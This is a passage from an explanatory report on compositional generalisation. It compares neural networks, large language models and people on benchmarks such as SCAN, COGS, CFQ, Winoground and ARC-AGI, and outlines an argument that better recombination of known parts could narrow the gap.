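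Prompting can also solve SCAN. In 2022, Denny Zhou and colleagues reached 99.7% accuracy with least-to-most prompting, which first asks a language model to break a command into simpler ones. For "look around right thrice and walk twice", the simpler commands are "look right", "look around right", "look around right thrice" and "walk twice". The model then translates them in order, with each answer added to the prompt for the next. The translation prompt contained only 14 worked examples.

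This works well for SCAN because "walk twice" always means WALK WALK, but in CFQ the translation of a phrase can depend on the rest of the question. In *Compositional Semantic Parsing with Large Language Models*, Drozdov, Schärli and colleagues (2022) therefore had a model analyse the grammar of each question. They then selected training examples with similar structure and had the model translate a series of simpler questions before the full one. The table compares their results with earlier ones. T5 is a pretrained language model, and the CFQ scores are averages over the three splits.

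| System | What changed | COGS | CFQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5-base | Nothing (ordinary fine-tuning) | 89.8% | 34.6% |
| T5-3B | A larger model | – | 49.5% |
| T5-3B with intermediate representations | The format of the output | – | 83.9% |
| LeAR | The architecture | 97.7% | 90.9% |
| T5-base with CSL | Extra training examples, generated from an inferred grammar | 99.5% | – |
| Dynamic least-to-most | The prompt | 99.2% | 95.0% |

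T5-3B's score on CFQ rose by 34 points when researchers simplified the format of the queries, so much of the original difficulty came from the notation. The prompting result also depended on human help. Drozdov and colleagues wrote examples of how to analyse a sentence, replaced 52 obscure database codes with readable names, and chose the 89 candidate examples for COGS by hand to cover different kinds of verb. On 500 CFQ questions, their method answered 94.4% correctly, compared with 80.8% for an ordinary few-shot prompt with the same model. Even with the ordinary prompt, the model did far better than the first networks, and the supplied decomposition removed most of the remaining errors.

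Ordinary fine-tuning still falls short of these results. Fu and Liu's 2026 experiments, in which Llama 3.1 8B did badly on SCAN's length split, also tested Qwen 2.5 7B and included COGS and CFQ. With or without reinforcement learning, the two models scored from 81% to 84% on COGS and from 79% to 84% on CFQ. Their best score on SCAN's "turn left" split was 79%, below the 90% of the much smaller network from 2017. The comparison is not quite fair, because Lake and Baroni repeated the bare command "turn left" until it made up a tenth of the training examples, and their networks did worse without this repetition.

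### Do the training data determine the answer?

A model can fail a compositional test because the training data doesn't establish the rule that the test's designers had in mind. The training data in SCAN's "jump" split doesn't show that "jump" combines with other words the way "walk" does, and some SCAN commands do combine differently. For example, "walk" can take the modifier "left", but "turn left" already has a direction and cannot take another.

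Lake and Baroni acknowledge that the "jump" split may give a network too little evidence, so they added some longer commands with "jump" to the training set. The network got 38.3% of the remaining "jump" commands right with eight added commands, 77.8% with 16 and 88.4% with 32. Eight examples should make the intended rule fairly clear to a person, so a lack of evidence explains only part of the original failure. The gradual improvement also suggests that the network did not learn a general rule all at once.

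*Jump to better conclusions* (2018), a direct response to this work, argues that SCAN does not necessarily test for strong generalisation. It proposes also running the task in reverse, from actions to commands. In reverse, an input can have more than one correct answer. For example, WALK WALK could come from "walk twice" or "walk and walk", so a fair scoring rule has to accept both.

Whether a test is fair also depends on how much of the training data a model receives. COGS gives different labels to the child in "the child laughed", who acts, and the ice in "the ice melted", which undergoes a change. Drozdov and colleagues point out that knowing which label a verb needs can be impossible without an example of its translation. A model trained on all 24,155 COGS training sentences may have seen such an example, while a model given a dozen sentences in its prompt may not have. A model that gets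 the label wrong for lack of an example may still be able to combine known parts.

### Separating length from novelty

Tests with sequences longer than those in training usually contain new combinations too. One command in SCAN's length split is "jump around left twice and walk opposite right thrice", which requires 25 actions. The training set contains both halves of this command, but no command that joins phrases of these two kinds. A model could fail because it cannot combine the halves or because it has never produced more than 22 actions.

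To find out how much stopping too early lowered the scores, Lake and Baroni forced the networks to produce outputs of the correct length. The network that did best on this split improved from 20.8% to 60.2%, but the network that did best overall improved only from 13.8% to 23.6%.

The notation can add another length effect. In the COGS example above, the number in x₄ is the position of "cake" in the sentence, counting from zero. A longer sentence requires higher numbers, which may be rare or absent in the training data, so a model may produce the wrong output even if it has understood every phrase. Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues argued in 2023 that such incidental details of the logical forms distort what COGS measures. Drozdov and colleagues used an equivalent notation without these variables.

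*What Do Current Systematic Generalization Tasks Miss?* (Qi, Ye and Bian, 2026) introduces TranSGrid, a task that can test new combinations without extra length. A model receives two 6 by 6 boards of digits and must find a sequence of actions that turns the first into the second. The actions shift a row or column, swap neighbouring rows or columns, or rotate a 2 by 2 block. Any sequence that produces the target board counts as correct. In SCAN, by contrast, the actions are named in the command, so a model only has to translate them.

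Qi and colleagues trained seven small transformers, with about 1 million to 88 million parameters, on 30 million examples that required one to nine actions. They compared the models' performance on TranSGrid and on an ordinary test set generated in the same way as the training data. Both test sets go up to 12 actions. In many TranSGrid examples, the actions partly cancel each other. A sequence of five actions may leave only a few digits in new places, which makes it hard to work out what the actions were.

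The largest model solved 79.6% of the ordinary test but only 55.3% of TranSGrid. On the hard part of TranSGrid, which requires 9 to 12 actions, it solved 15.8%. Qi and colleagues then made the task easier in two ways. In one version, the actions affect separate parts of the board, so they do not interfere. In the other, the model receives all the actions except the last.

| Test | Solved at the first attempt | Solved by any of eight attempts |
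|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test | 79.6% | 80.2% |
| TranSGrid | 55.3% | 61.6% |
| Actions on separate parts of the board | 78.4% | 79.9% |
| All actions but the last supplied | 65.3% | 78.4% |

The first change removed nearly all of the gap. The second did so only when the model had eight attempts, a lenient standard when a single action is missing.

Length explains part of the 15.8%, because three quarters of the hard examples require more actions than any training example. We can remove its effect from the overall scores by working out how much the longer examples contribute. Examples with at most nine actions make up 75% of TranSGrid. Qi and colleagues left the longer ones unchanged when they separated the actions, so these add the same number of points to the 55.3% on the original version and the 78.4% on the version with separate actions. They add at least 3.4 points, because the shorter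 examples can supply at most 75 of the 78.4, and at most 5.25, because all the solved hard examples together make up 5.25 points. The largest model therefore solved between 67% and 69% of the shorter examples in the original version and at least 97% in the version with separate actions, so the gap between the versions remains without any extra length.

Qi and colleagues conclude that older benchmarks do not test whether a model can learn how actions interact or infer actions from a goal. There is good evidence that these tasks are harder, but the controls do not fully separate the two abilities. Actions on separate parts of the board don't hide each other's effects, so they are also easier to infer. TranSGrid also does not guarantee that its combinations are absent from training. For example, there are only 7,396 possible two-action sequences, and the training data probably included all of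 them on other boards.

### Unseen pairs and rearranged captions

Benchmarks for images depend on labels that people have attached, because photographs have no grammar. MIT-States, which uses labels such as "rusty wire", has 115 attributes and 245 objects. These allow 28,175 pairs, of which about 2,000 occur in the images. In the usual split, about 1,260 pairs occur in training, and the test adds 400 new pairs whose attribute and object both occur in training pairs. C-GQA does the same for everyday scenes, with thousands of pairs. A test is much harder when the model must choose from all possible pairs rather than only those in the dataset.

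These attributes are less consistent primitives than the words in SCAN. Slicing looks different on an apple and on a loaf of bread, so a model that has learned "sliced bread" and "apple" may still lack the information it needs to recognise a sliced apple. The test pairs may also not be new to the model, because researchers usually start from a network pretrained on other images. The old split of Animals with Attributes had the same problem with its supposedly unseen classes.

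Caption-matching tests check whether a model links each word to the right part of an image. A test might show a woman riding a horse and offer the captions "a woman rides a horse" and "a horse rides a woman". A language model can choose the right caption without the image, because horses rarely ride people. Text-only models passed some benchmarks this way. Cheng-Yu Hsieh and colleagues introduced SugarCrepe in 2023 to prevent this, using wrong captions that sound natural. But *Evaluating Compositional Generalisation in VLMs and Diffusion Models* (Pearson, Wray and colleagues, 2025) notes that the right caption is still more likely in the training text.

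Winoground, which Tristan Thrush and colleagues introduced in 2022, is designed so that a model can't succeed by using the captions alone. Each item has two images and two captions that contain the same words in a different order. A text-only model scores the same caption higher for both images, so it gets one image wrong and receives no credit for the item. Full credit requires both correct matches to score higher than both wrong ones, which would happen by chance one time in six. One weakness is that some items seem to require common sense and knowledge of the world as well as composition.

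Pearson and colleagues used simpler images, with coloured cubes, spheres, cylinders and cones on a plain background, and withheld some combinations from training. They compared three fine-tuned models:

- CLIP, which processes the image and the caption separately and compares the results.
- ViLT, a transformer that processes both together.
- Diffusion Classifier, which uses the image generator Stable Diffusion. It adds noise to an image and chooses the caption that best helps the generator predict that noise.

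In the harder tests, a model chose among five labels, including swaps such as "yellow cone" and "cyan cube" for an image of a yellow cube and a cyan cone. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time. The table shows accuracy on combinations withheld from fine-tuning.

| Test | CLIP | ViLT | Diffusion Classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| One object, choice of all colours and shapes | 91.2% | 77.2% | 99.5% |
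| Two objects, no swaps | 80.2% | 99.3% | 72.8% |
| Two objects, with swaps | 23.4% | 83.5% | 73.0% |
| Left and right, no swaps | 94.1% | 65.0% | 87.2% |
| Left and right, with swaps | 34.8% | 25.5% | 38.3% |

CLIP usually recognised a single object with a new combination of colour and shape. When there were two objects, its accuracy fell almost to chance once the options included descriptions with the objects' colours swapped, so it apparently detected the colours and shapes without linking each colour to the right shape. ViLT linked them much better. None of the models could reliably distinguish "cube left of sphere" from "cube right of sphere".

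Two further checks point to the same weakness. CLIP's text representations of all four arrangements of the same two shapes were almost identical. After fine-tuning, Stable Diffusion drew a cylinder on the left and a cone on the right, as in its training data, even when the prompt asked for the opposite arrangement. However, the fine-tuning set for relations had only 440 images and all three models are several years old, so these scores don't show the limits of current systems.

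### Combinations missing from CLIP's pretraining data

Pearson and colleagues controlled the fine-tuning data but not the pretraining data. In *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks*, Wiedemer, Sharma and colleagues (2025) searched the pretraining data directly. From two standard collections of captioned photographs, they kept the test examples whose objects had each occurred in pretraining but never all together. The models had to find the right photograph for a caption, or the right caption for a photograph, and succeeded if it was among their top ten choices.

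CLIP models found photographs about as well for these new combinations as for familiar ones, and did only slightly worse at finding captions. This held for several architectures and for pretraining sets of 3 million to 400 million images. Success rose steadily with the geometric mean of how often each object had occurred,

(f₁ × f₂ × … × f_n)^(1/n).

If one object occurs a million times and another 100 times, the geometric mean of their counts is 10,000, the same as for two objects that each occur 10,000 times. A rare object therefore lowers the predicted success considerably, even when the other object is very common. Wiedemer and colleagues conclude that CLIP learns to represent objects independently and that balancing how often they occur would help.

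The combinations may be less new than they seem. The search used the method of Udandarao and colleagues, which misses objects that a caption leaves out. For a photograph with four objects, it also excluded only the full set of four, so any two or three of them could have occurred together. The larger difference from the swapped-label tests is that a model can find a photograph of a dog and a bicycle by detecting each object, without representing which one is on the left. CLIP's success here is therefore compatible with its failure to link colours to shapes.

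### How many attributes are shared with training

Another way to control the training data is to train models from scratch on images with known attributes. Camposampiero, Barbiero and colleagues (2025) did this in *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization*. They used six datasets and more than 5,000 training runs, including some that started from pretrained networks for comparison. They graded each test by how many attributes a test image shares with the most similar training image.

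Suppose the attributes are size, shape and colour, and the test image shows a small blue cube. If the training set contains small blue balls, the closest training image shares two attributes with the test image, and a model that treats "small and blue" as a single unit could still succeed. In a stricter test, the training set has small things, blue things and cubes, but nothing that combines any two of these, so the closest training image shares only one attribute. To succeed, the model must have learned each attribute separately.

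Accuracy mostly rose with the number of attributes that test images shared with the closest training images, even with the number of training images and combinations held fixed. Almost all models had perfect accuracy when the test combinations also occurred in training, and none generalised properly to attribute values absent from training. On two of the datasets, most models were close to 100% when the closest training images shared at least two attributes with the test images, but did poorly when they shared only one. Two benchmarks can therefore both test new combinations and give very different scores for the same model.

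Pretrained networks generally did worse than networks trained from scratch, and training for much longer did not help. Using a separate network for each attribute scored 21 points higher on average than the best standard architecture, but it multiplied the number of parameters. Camposampiero and colleagues obtained a similar benefit with fewer added parameters by separating only the first layer. On I-RAVEN, a set of abstract puzzle images, this raised the accuracy of a standard network from 11.3% to 66.2% with at most 16% more parameters. An answer counted as correct only if every attribute was right, which makes the scores look low. For example, a model that gets each of five attributes right 80% of the time, independently, would score 33%.

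Both the strict tests and the remedy require labels for every attribute. Camposampiero and colleagues present some evidence that the pattern would also hold for noisier, more realistic images, but their main experiments use datasets built from known attributes.

### Recombining questions for frontier models

Researchers outside the laboratories cannot search the pretraining data of the leading language models for combinations that are missing from it. Liu, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *From 0-Order Selection to 2-Order Judgment*, instead build new questions from existing ones. They take a multiple-choice question with four options, label the options as statements I to IV, and write new options that combine these statements. If statement II was the right answer, then "only II is true", "I or II is true" and "neither I nor III is true" are all correct, while "II is not true" is wrong. The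 model has to select every correct option.

The evaluation covered twelve models: GPT-5.4 and o3 from OpenAI, Claude Opus 4.6 from Anthropic, Gemini 3.1 Pro from Google, DeepSeek-R1, V3.2 and V4-Pro, GLM-4.7 and GLM-5 from Zhipu, Kimi K2.5 from Moonshot, and Qwen3.5-Plus and Qwen3.6-Plus from Alibaba. The models answered between 52% and 74% of difficult questions correctly in the original format. Their accuracy fell by 26 to 56 percentage points on recombined questions, where GLM-5 did best with 38.3%, GPT-5.4 got 31.7%, and Qwen3.6-Plus got 5.0%. The accuracy of thirty graduate volunteers fell much less, from 84.0% to 79.5%.

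The exact size of the drop is uncertain. The original and recombined questions came from different parts of the collection, and the test chose each new question based on the model's earlier answers, while the volunteers answered a fixed set. Each model answered at most 60 questions of each kind, so a score of 30% has a standard error of at least about six percentage points.

Much of the difficulty came from having to select several options. The models were right 31.2% of the time when one option was correct and 12.4% when two or more were. In 58.3% of the responses, the model stopped after finding one or two correct options, even though it had identified others in its reasoning. Liu and colleagues blame training that rewards a single right answer. That could explain many of the failures even if the models can combine statements, but not the low score on questions with only one correct option.

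Liu and colleagues also argue that recombination makes memorised answers useless. Their calculation assumes that the model cannot relate the new options to the old ones. But a model that has memorised II as the answer can work out every new option by logic if it can also use the fact that only one of the original statements is right. The test can therefore show whether a model combines several logical steps correctly, but a correct result does not prove that it understood the original question.

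### Has the model already seen the combinations?

A combination can be missing from a benchmark's training set but present in a model's pretraining data. Xu, Wang and Wang (2026) call this combination leakage in *Investigating More Explainable and Partition-Free Compositionality Estimation for LLMs*. SCAN has been public since 2017, and web text contains countless combinations of ordinary words. Holding out more of the benchmark doesn't help, because the designer of a split controls only the benchmark's own data.

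Xu and colleagues avoid the problem by giving the model all the examples and asking for a program that reproduces them. In their task, each of 16 four-letter strings corresponds to a 4 by 4 grid, and each letter determines four of the 16 cells. A program that captures this structure needs a table with eight entries, one for each possible letter, and each entry links one letter to four cells. The size of this table is 8 × (1 + 4) = 40. A program that simply lists every string with its whole grid has a table of size 16 × (4 + 16) = 320. For a table of size L between these limits, the score is

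100 × (320 − L) / (320 − 40),

after the researchers increase L by 20 for each string that the program gets wrong.

OpenAI's o3-mini scored 95.7 on average when each letter controlled one row of the grid, but only 0.7 when each letter controlled four scattered cells. In the second case, its programs still gave the right grid for nearly every string, but most of them were close to a complete list of the examples. On a test that checked only the outputs, o3-mini would have received almost full marks in both cases, even though it found the underlying rule only when the cells formed a familiar pattern.

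This method shows whether a model has found a compositional rule, but it no longer tests performance on a missing combination. It also depends on the model's ability to express a rule as a program, which may differ from its ability to use the rule. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may well find the rule for scattered cells too.

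## How human and machine generalisation compare

Many writers say that people generalise better than machines, but this could mean several things:

- People need fewer examples. If a person needs two labelled pictures of a new animal to reach 90% accuracy and a network needs 200, the gap is a factor of 100.
- People lose less accuracy under distribution shift. The gap is then [M(P) − M(Q)] − [H(P) − H(Q)], where M is the machine's accuracy, H is human accuracy, P is the familiar kind of data and Q is the shifted kind.
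- People recombine known parts more consistently. The formula is the same, except that P contains familiar combinations and Q contains new combinations of the same parts.

A machine can match people on one measure of generalisation but not on another. Suppose a network's accuracy falls from 99% on clear photographs to 80% on blurred ones, while human accuracy falls from 95% to 80%. They do equally well on blurred photographs, but the network has lost four percentage points more, and it may have needed a million training images to reach 80%.

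### Process, product and operator

Ilievski and colleagues explain the gap by separating three meanings of "generalisation". It can be a process (forming something general from examples), a product (the resulting concept, rule or model) or an operator (applying that product to new data). For example, a child who has seen several cats forms a concept of a cat, then applies it to recognise a cat in a sketch.

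A learner can generalise by abstracting a general idea from examples, extending it to further cases, or adapting it by analogy to a different situation. In machine learning, these roughly correspond to ordinary training, few-shot or continual learning, and transfer between tasks. The result can be a definition, a list of attributes, a typical example, a set of remembered examples or a probability distribution.

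Ilievski and colleagues argue that people and statistical models generalise differently. People form sparse abstractions that they can combine or carry over to new situations, often by reasoning about causes. Statistical models extract patterns and probability distributions from large amounts of data. These differences lead to different results on new data. Both can also overgeneralise, which leads people to stereotype and language models to state false facts.

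This account comes from a literature review and is hard to test directly, because experiments mostly observe the operator (the answers to new questions), and two learners with different products can give the same answers. Ilievski and colleagues also say that statistical methods generalise only within the observed distribution, which is too strong given the vision results below.

### Learning invented words

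Lake, Linzen and Baroni (2019), in *Human few-shot learning of compositional instructions*, tested people on a task similar to SCAN, but with invented words so that knowing English would help less. Each instruction stands for a row of coloured circles:

| Instruction | Correct output |
|---|---|
| dax | RED |
| wif | GREEN |
| lug | BLUE |
| dax fep | RED RED RED |
| wif blicket dax | GREEN RED GREEN |
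| dax kiki lug | BLUE RED |
| wif blicket dax kiki lug | BLUE GREEN RED GREEN |

"Fep" repeats a colour three times, "blicket" puts one colour on either side of another, and "kiki" swaps what comes before it with what comes after it. In the last row, "wif blicket dax" gives GREEN RED GREEN, and "kiki" then moves BLUE to the front.

The researchers recruited 30 people online and gave them 14 examples, including two for each of the three functions. The examples stayed on the screen during the test, so nobody had to memorise them. A fourth colour word, "zup", appeared only by itself in the examples but was part of every test instruction, like "jump" in SCAN.

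People correctly followed 84.3% of the instructions with a single function and 76.0% of those that combined functions. They got 72.5% right when the answer had six circles, although no example had more than four. These figures exclude people who failed attention checks or did not learn the examples. With everyone included, overall accuracy was 72.0%.

Recurrent networks trained on the same 14 examples got at most 2.5% right. But the networks started with random parameters, whereas the participants were adults who already knew at least one language. The experiment therefore can't show whether the large gap comes from a better way of learning or from useful prior knowledge.

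The mistakes give some idea of what that knowledge is. In 24.4% of the errors, people translated word by word, as if "fep" named another colour. In 23.3% of the errors on instructions with "kiki", they kept the colours in the order of the words instead of swapping them. Both habits would be sensible guesses in many real languages.

In a second experiment, Lake and colleagues asked people questions that the examples could not settle. One question told them that "dax" means RED and asked what "zup" means, with only red and blue circles available. Of 22 people, 18 answered with a single blue circle. They apparently assumed that different words have different meanings, as children also do when learning words. People generalise well from a few examples only because they start with assumptions, as the no-free-lunch theorems imply.

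### Practising on 100,000 small languages

*Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network* (Lake and Baroni, 2023) describes an attempt to teach a network assumptions similar to people's through practice. The method, meta-learning for compositionality (MLC), trains the network on many small tasks so that it gets better at learning new ones from examples.

The network was a small transformer with about 1.4 million parameters, trained on 100,000 episodes. Each episode had its own randomly generated grammar. The network received examples of instructions and outputs, but not the grammar, and had to carry out new instructions. "Dax" might mean RED in one episode and "repeat three times" in the next, so memorising one meaning did not help. In the test, the parameters stayed fixed and the network received the same 14 examples as people did. No training grammar matched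 the test grammar, even with the words or colours swapped.

| | People | MLC network |
|---|---|---|
| Correct on all test instructions | 80.7% | 82.4% |
| Correct on outputs longer than any example | 72.5% | 77.8% |
| Word-by-word translations, as a share of all errors | 24.4% | 56.3% |
| Order kept, as a share of errors with "kiki" | 23.3% | 13.8% |

The human results probably come from the 2019 experiment rather than an independent replication, since the numbers of participants and the error rates match. The network's scores come from sampling its answers according to their probabilities. When it always gave its most probable answer, the best training run got every instruction right.

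The similar errors are less impressive than the accuracy, because Lake and Baroni included wrong answers of these kinds in the training data, at roughly the human rate, to model human behaviour. *The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning* provides better evidence of an unplanned similarity. Its meta-trained network could handle new combinations of colours and animals and, like people, learned better from examples grouped into blocks than from mixed ones.

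One objection to MLC is that it trains a network on the same kind of task used to test it, and its results on older benchmarks support this objection. On SCAN's "jump" split, MLC reduced the error rate from 99.27% with ordinary training to 0.22%. On the parts of COGS that test new uses of words, it reduced the error rate from 6.08% to 0.87%. But on SCAN's length split and on three types of new sentence structure in COGS, the MLC network got everything wrong.

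Lake and Baroni accept this limitation, concluding that MLC works when the new task resembles the training tasks, even if the test instructions combine words in ways the supplied examples don't. In this report's terms, the grammar-learning task was in distribution and only the recombination within it was new. The result is still a strong reply to Fodor and Pylyshyn, because an ordinary transformer learned to recombine words systematically without added symbolic machinery. It doesn't show that ordinary training would produce the same ability.

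People have also had practice. Lake and Baroni point out that children get better at learning words as they grow up, though they don't suggest that children learn from thousands of random grammars.

### Recognising distorted pictures

For a long time, neural networks were much worse than people at recognising distorted pictures. *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues, 2021) measured how much of this gap remained by testing 90 people and 52 models on 17 datasets. These included sketches, silhouettes and photographs with added noise or blur. People saw each picture for a fifth of a second and then chose one of 16 categories, such as "chair" or "dog", giving 85,120 answers in total.

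The best models matched or beat people on most of the datasets. More training data helped more than a better architecture, and some of the most accurate models had trained on hundreds of millions of pictures. The short viewing time put people at a disadvantage. Geirhos and colleagues kept it short and followed each picture with a noise pattern to limit how much the brain could reprocess the picture. This makes the comparison fairer to networks that process each picture in a single pass, but it doesn't measure how well people do with unlimited time.

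People and models also failed on different pictures. Geirhos and colleagues measured this with error consistency,

κ = (o − e) / (1 − e),

where o is the share of pictures that both get right or both get wrong, and e is the share we would expect if their errors were independent. If a person and a model are each right 80% of the time, then e = 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68%. If they agree on 76% of the pictures, κ = 0.08/0.32 = 0.25. A κ of 1 would mean that they fail on exactly the same pictures. Even very different models tended to fail on the same pictures as each other, but not on the same ones as people.

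Noise and blur are common on the web, so they may not be new to web-trained models. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) therefore designed six stranger distortions. One rebuilds a photograph as a mosaic of smaller pictures, another breaks it into bent vertical strips, and a third covers it with stickers. When image features were compared, pictures with the new distortions were further from web images than pictures with the older ones were. This supports, but can't prove, the claim that the distortions were new to the models.

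Nineteen students saw each picture for 2.5 seconds and could earn a bonus for accuracy. The best model and the best person did about equally well on the mosaics, the vertical strips and the pictures with digital "glitches", although people beat every model on the most severe version of the vertical strips. The best model was far more accurate on the stickers, the overlaid geometric shapes and the checkerboard of changed brightness.

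Li and colleagues describe this as a change from people outperforming models to the best models matching or outperforming people. They compared the best of 58 vision models with the best of 19 people on each distortion, so the result doesn't describe a typical model or person. The underlying photographs came from ImageNet, which most of the models had trained on, so only the distortions were new. Within those limits, the result is good evidence that the gap in accuracy has closed for this kind of shift. People and models still made different errors, with error consistency between them ranging from 0 to 0.4, about the same as in earlier work.

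Another problem is that nobody can list a person's training distribution, so it is unclear which pictures are out of distribution for people. In a new analysis of the data from Geirhos and colleagues, Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, use difficulty instead. They give each distortion the score

Δ = (mean logit on distorted pictures − mean logit on clear pictures) / (standard deviation on clear pictures),

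where the logit of an accuracy a is ln[a/(1 − a)]. An accuracy of 95% has a logit of 2.94, and 75% has a logit of 1.10. If accuracy falls from 95% to 75% and the standard deviation is 0.5, the score is −3.7.

When errors were compared at similar levels of difficulty, models that combine images and language, such as CLIP, made the most human-like errors overall. Convolutional networks made more human-like errors than vision transformers when the distortion was mild, but transformers did when it was severe. No model agreed with people nearly as well as people agreed with each other. However, a picture can be difficult without being novel. A very blurred picture is hard even for someone who sees blurred pictures every day, because it contains too little information.

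These experiments measure accuracy under shift but don't measure how many examples a learner needs. The review *How does the primate brain combine generative and discriminative computations in vision?* reports an experiment in which people learned to recognise new objects from fewer than ten examples, faster than the strongest convolutional networks tested.

### Finding the rule: ARC-AGI-1, 2 and 3

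The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), which the AI researcher François Chollet introduced in 2019, tests whether a solver can work out a rule from a few examples and apply it to a new case. Scientific American's *AI's Achilles Heel* describes the tests as small puzzles made of coloured grids. A rule might be to fill every enclosed area with red.

The original puzzles, now called ARC-AGI-1, were easy for the people who tried them. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), two people scored 97% and 98% on the private test set. A harder version, ARC-AGI-2, includes only puzzles that at least two people solved, out of the two to ten members of the public who tried each one. OpenAI's o3 scored about 3% on this version in 2025.

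The winning score on ARC-AGI-2 in the annual ARC Prize competition rose from 24.03% in 2025 to 91.25% in 2026, as Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026*.

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with 135 small games. Players know which actions are available but must discover the rules and the goal by playing. Frontier models scored below 1% at launch. The table gives later scores from *Results*, the leaderboard of ARC Prize, the nonprofit that runs the tests.

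| Model, with date in 2026 | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6, July | 97.5% | 92.5% | 7.78% |
| GPT-6, September | 98.5% | 95.0% | 99.95% |
| Inkling 2 Small, November | 96.5% | 81.7% | 2.55% |
| Claude Fable 5.2, November | 98.5% | 93.8% | 97.72% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, November | 98.5% | 94.2% | 99.09% |
| GPT-6.2, November | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100.00% |

Inkling 2 Small, a model from Thinking Machines, solved most of the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles but made almost no progress on the games. Inferring a rule from prepared examples is evidently not enough for the games, where the player must also decide what to try.

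Much of the jump between GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 probably comes from the test set-up. In July, The Decoder reported that the official set-up discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning after every action. OpenAI tripled the score by keeping the reasoning and summarising older parts of the game (*How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*, 2026).

ARC Prize now tests models with two set-ups. In the standard one, a model carries forward only the notes it saves. The other, the "provider adapter", also preserves the model's hidden reasoning and condenses long histories. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports best scores for that model of 62.7% with the standard set-up and 99.9% with the adapter. The high November scores in the table are probably adapter scores too. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz reported in November 2026 that, with the standard set-up, GPT-6.2 Astra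 scored 70.3% and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79%.

The set-up with the adapter seems closer to the conditions under which people played, because people also remember what they were thinking a few moves ago. The standard set-up is more useful for comparing models from different companies. ARC Prize has good reason to restrict outside help. When researchers wrote a special program to help Claude Opus 4.6 play, the model scored 97.1% on a familiar game and 0% on an unfamiliar one, according to The Decoder. The adapter, however, contains no strategy for any particular game.

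With the adapter, GPT-6 Astra also used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. Players gather information about a game by taking actions, so this is direct evidence that the model needed less new experience than people did.

ARC Prize calls the result a major milestone but doesn't claim that the model has general intelligence. The games have fixed rules and clear goals, unlike much of the real world. The scores come from games that are not public, which makes it hard to memorise solutions, but developers can learn the format from 25 public games, so the type of test is no longer new.

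### Which people, and how much experience?

ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* describes tests with 458 members of the public, who had one attempt at each game. At least two people completed each game, and ARC Prize removed or revised games that were too hard, so "Humans can solve 100%" of ARC-AGI-3 does not mean that a typical person can. On the 25 public games, people completed 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. All ten people who played one of these games completed it, but only two of 14 completed another.

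The score also depends on which people the model is compared with. ARC Prize originally used the second-best human player, but one lucky run could set the standard for a level. It now uses the median number of actions among people who completed the level. The median is more representative, but it still excludes people who didn't finish.

Average human performance is less certain for ARC-AGI-2. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* notes that the benchmark's website gives it as 60%, without making clear which puzzles this figure covers. If it covers the test puzzles, the best models now score far above the average person.

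Prior experience is harder to compare. Both people and GPT-6 Astra can learn an ARC game from very little experience during the test, but the person has already spent a lifetime seeing, moving and playing games, and the model has trained on more text than anyone could read. Nobody knows how to convert one kind of experience into the other, so a claim about who needs fewer examples should specify which examples count. Prior experience can also include the test itself. Ilievski and colleagues cite a finding that ChatGPT did surprisingly well on benchmarks published before its release and much worse on later ones.

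Human accuracy on recombination is well below 100%. In the experiment with invented words, people got about a quarter of the combined instructions wrong, even with the examples in front of them. Some of those errors may come from boredom or haste, since the participants were paid online volunteers. A network that gets 90% right on such a task is inconsistent, but less so than the people who took the test.

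Some evidence still suggests that humans are better than models at recombination. On the recombined multiple-choice questions described earlier, leading models of early 2026 lost far more accuracy than graduate volunteers did. The answer format explains part of this difference, and the test did not include the newest models.

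## The argument that composition can narrow the gap

Many researchers think machines would generalise more like people if they were better at recombining what they already know. Lake, Ullman and colleagues (2016), in *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People*, argued that machines should use compositionality to extend their knowledge quickly to new tasks. Anirudh Goyal and Yoshua Bengio (2020), in *Inductive Biases for Deep Learning of Higher-Level Cognition*, wanted deep learning to incorporate systematicity and researchers to test for it out of distribution. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, note that nobody can train a model on every problem it will meet, so it has to solve new ones by combining familiar skills.

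None of these works sets out the argument step by step, but it needs four premises:

1. People handle much of what is new to them by recombining parts they know.
2. Many of the inputs on which machines fail are new combinations of parts that the machines know.
3. A learner that recombines needs data in proportion to the number of parts, not the number of combinations.
4. Developers can make machines recombine reliably.

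The conclusion is that recombination is one route to narrowing the gap between human and machine generalisation. This modest claim is true if better recombination would fix a worthwhile share of the cases where people do well and machines do badly, even if recombination doesn't explain all of human generalisation and machines don't recombine in the way people do. The claim has little to do with blurred or distorted photographs, where the best models have already caught up with people.

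If premise 1 were false, people would fail on the same inputs as machines, so better recombination might improve machines but wouldn't narrow a gap between them and people. If premise 3 were false, recombination would have no advantage over collecting examples of every combination.

### How people handle novelty

The experiment with invented words supports premise 1, since after only 14 examples people followed about three quarters of the instructions that combined functions. The main objection is that people also have other ways to handle novelty. Lake and colleagues themselves list compositionality alongside causal models, intuitive theories of physics and psychology, and learning how to learn. Someone whose torch stops working will try a new battery, even if they have never used that torch before, because they know roughly what makes a torch shine. Someone who knows that less water flows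 through a narrow pipe can guess, by analogy, that less current flows through a thin wire. People also learn new parts, as they did in the experiment when they learned the colour word "zup" on its own before they had to combine it with anything.

One can reply that these abilities also involve recombination. A causal model of a torch has parts, such as a battery, a switch and a bulb. An analogy matches the parts of one situation with those of another, and a new word is useful because it fits into familiar sentences. This reply is reasonable, but if any piece of knowledge can count as a part and any inference as a combination, then all novelty is recombination by definition and the premise becomes trivial.

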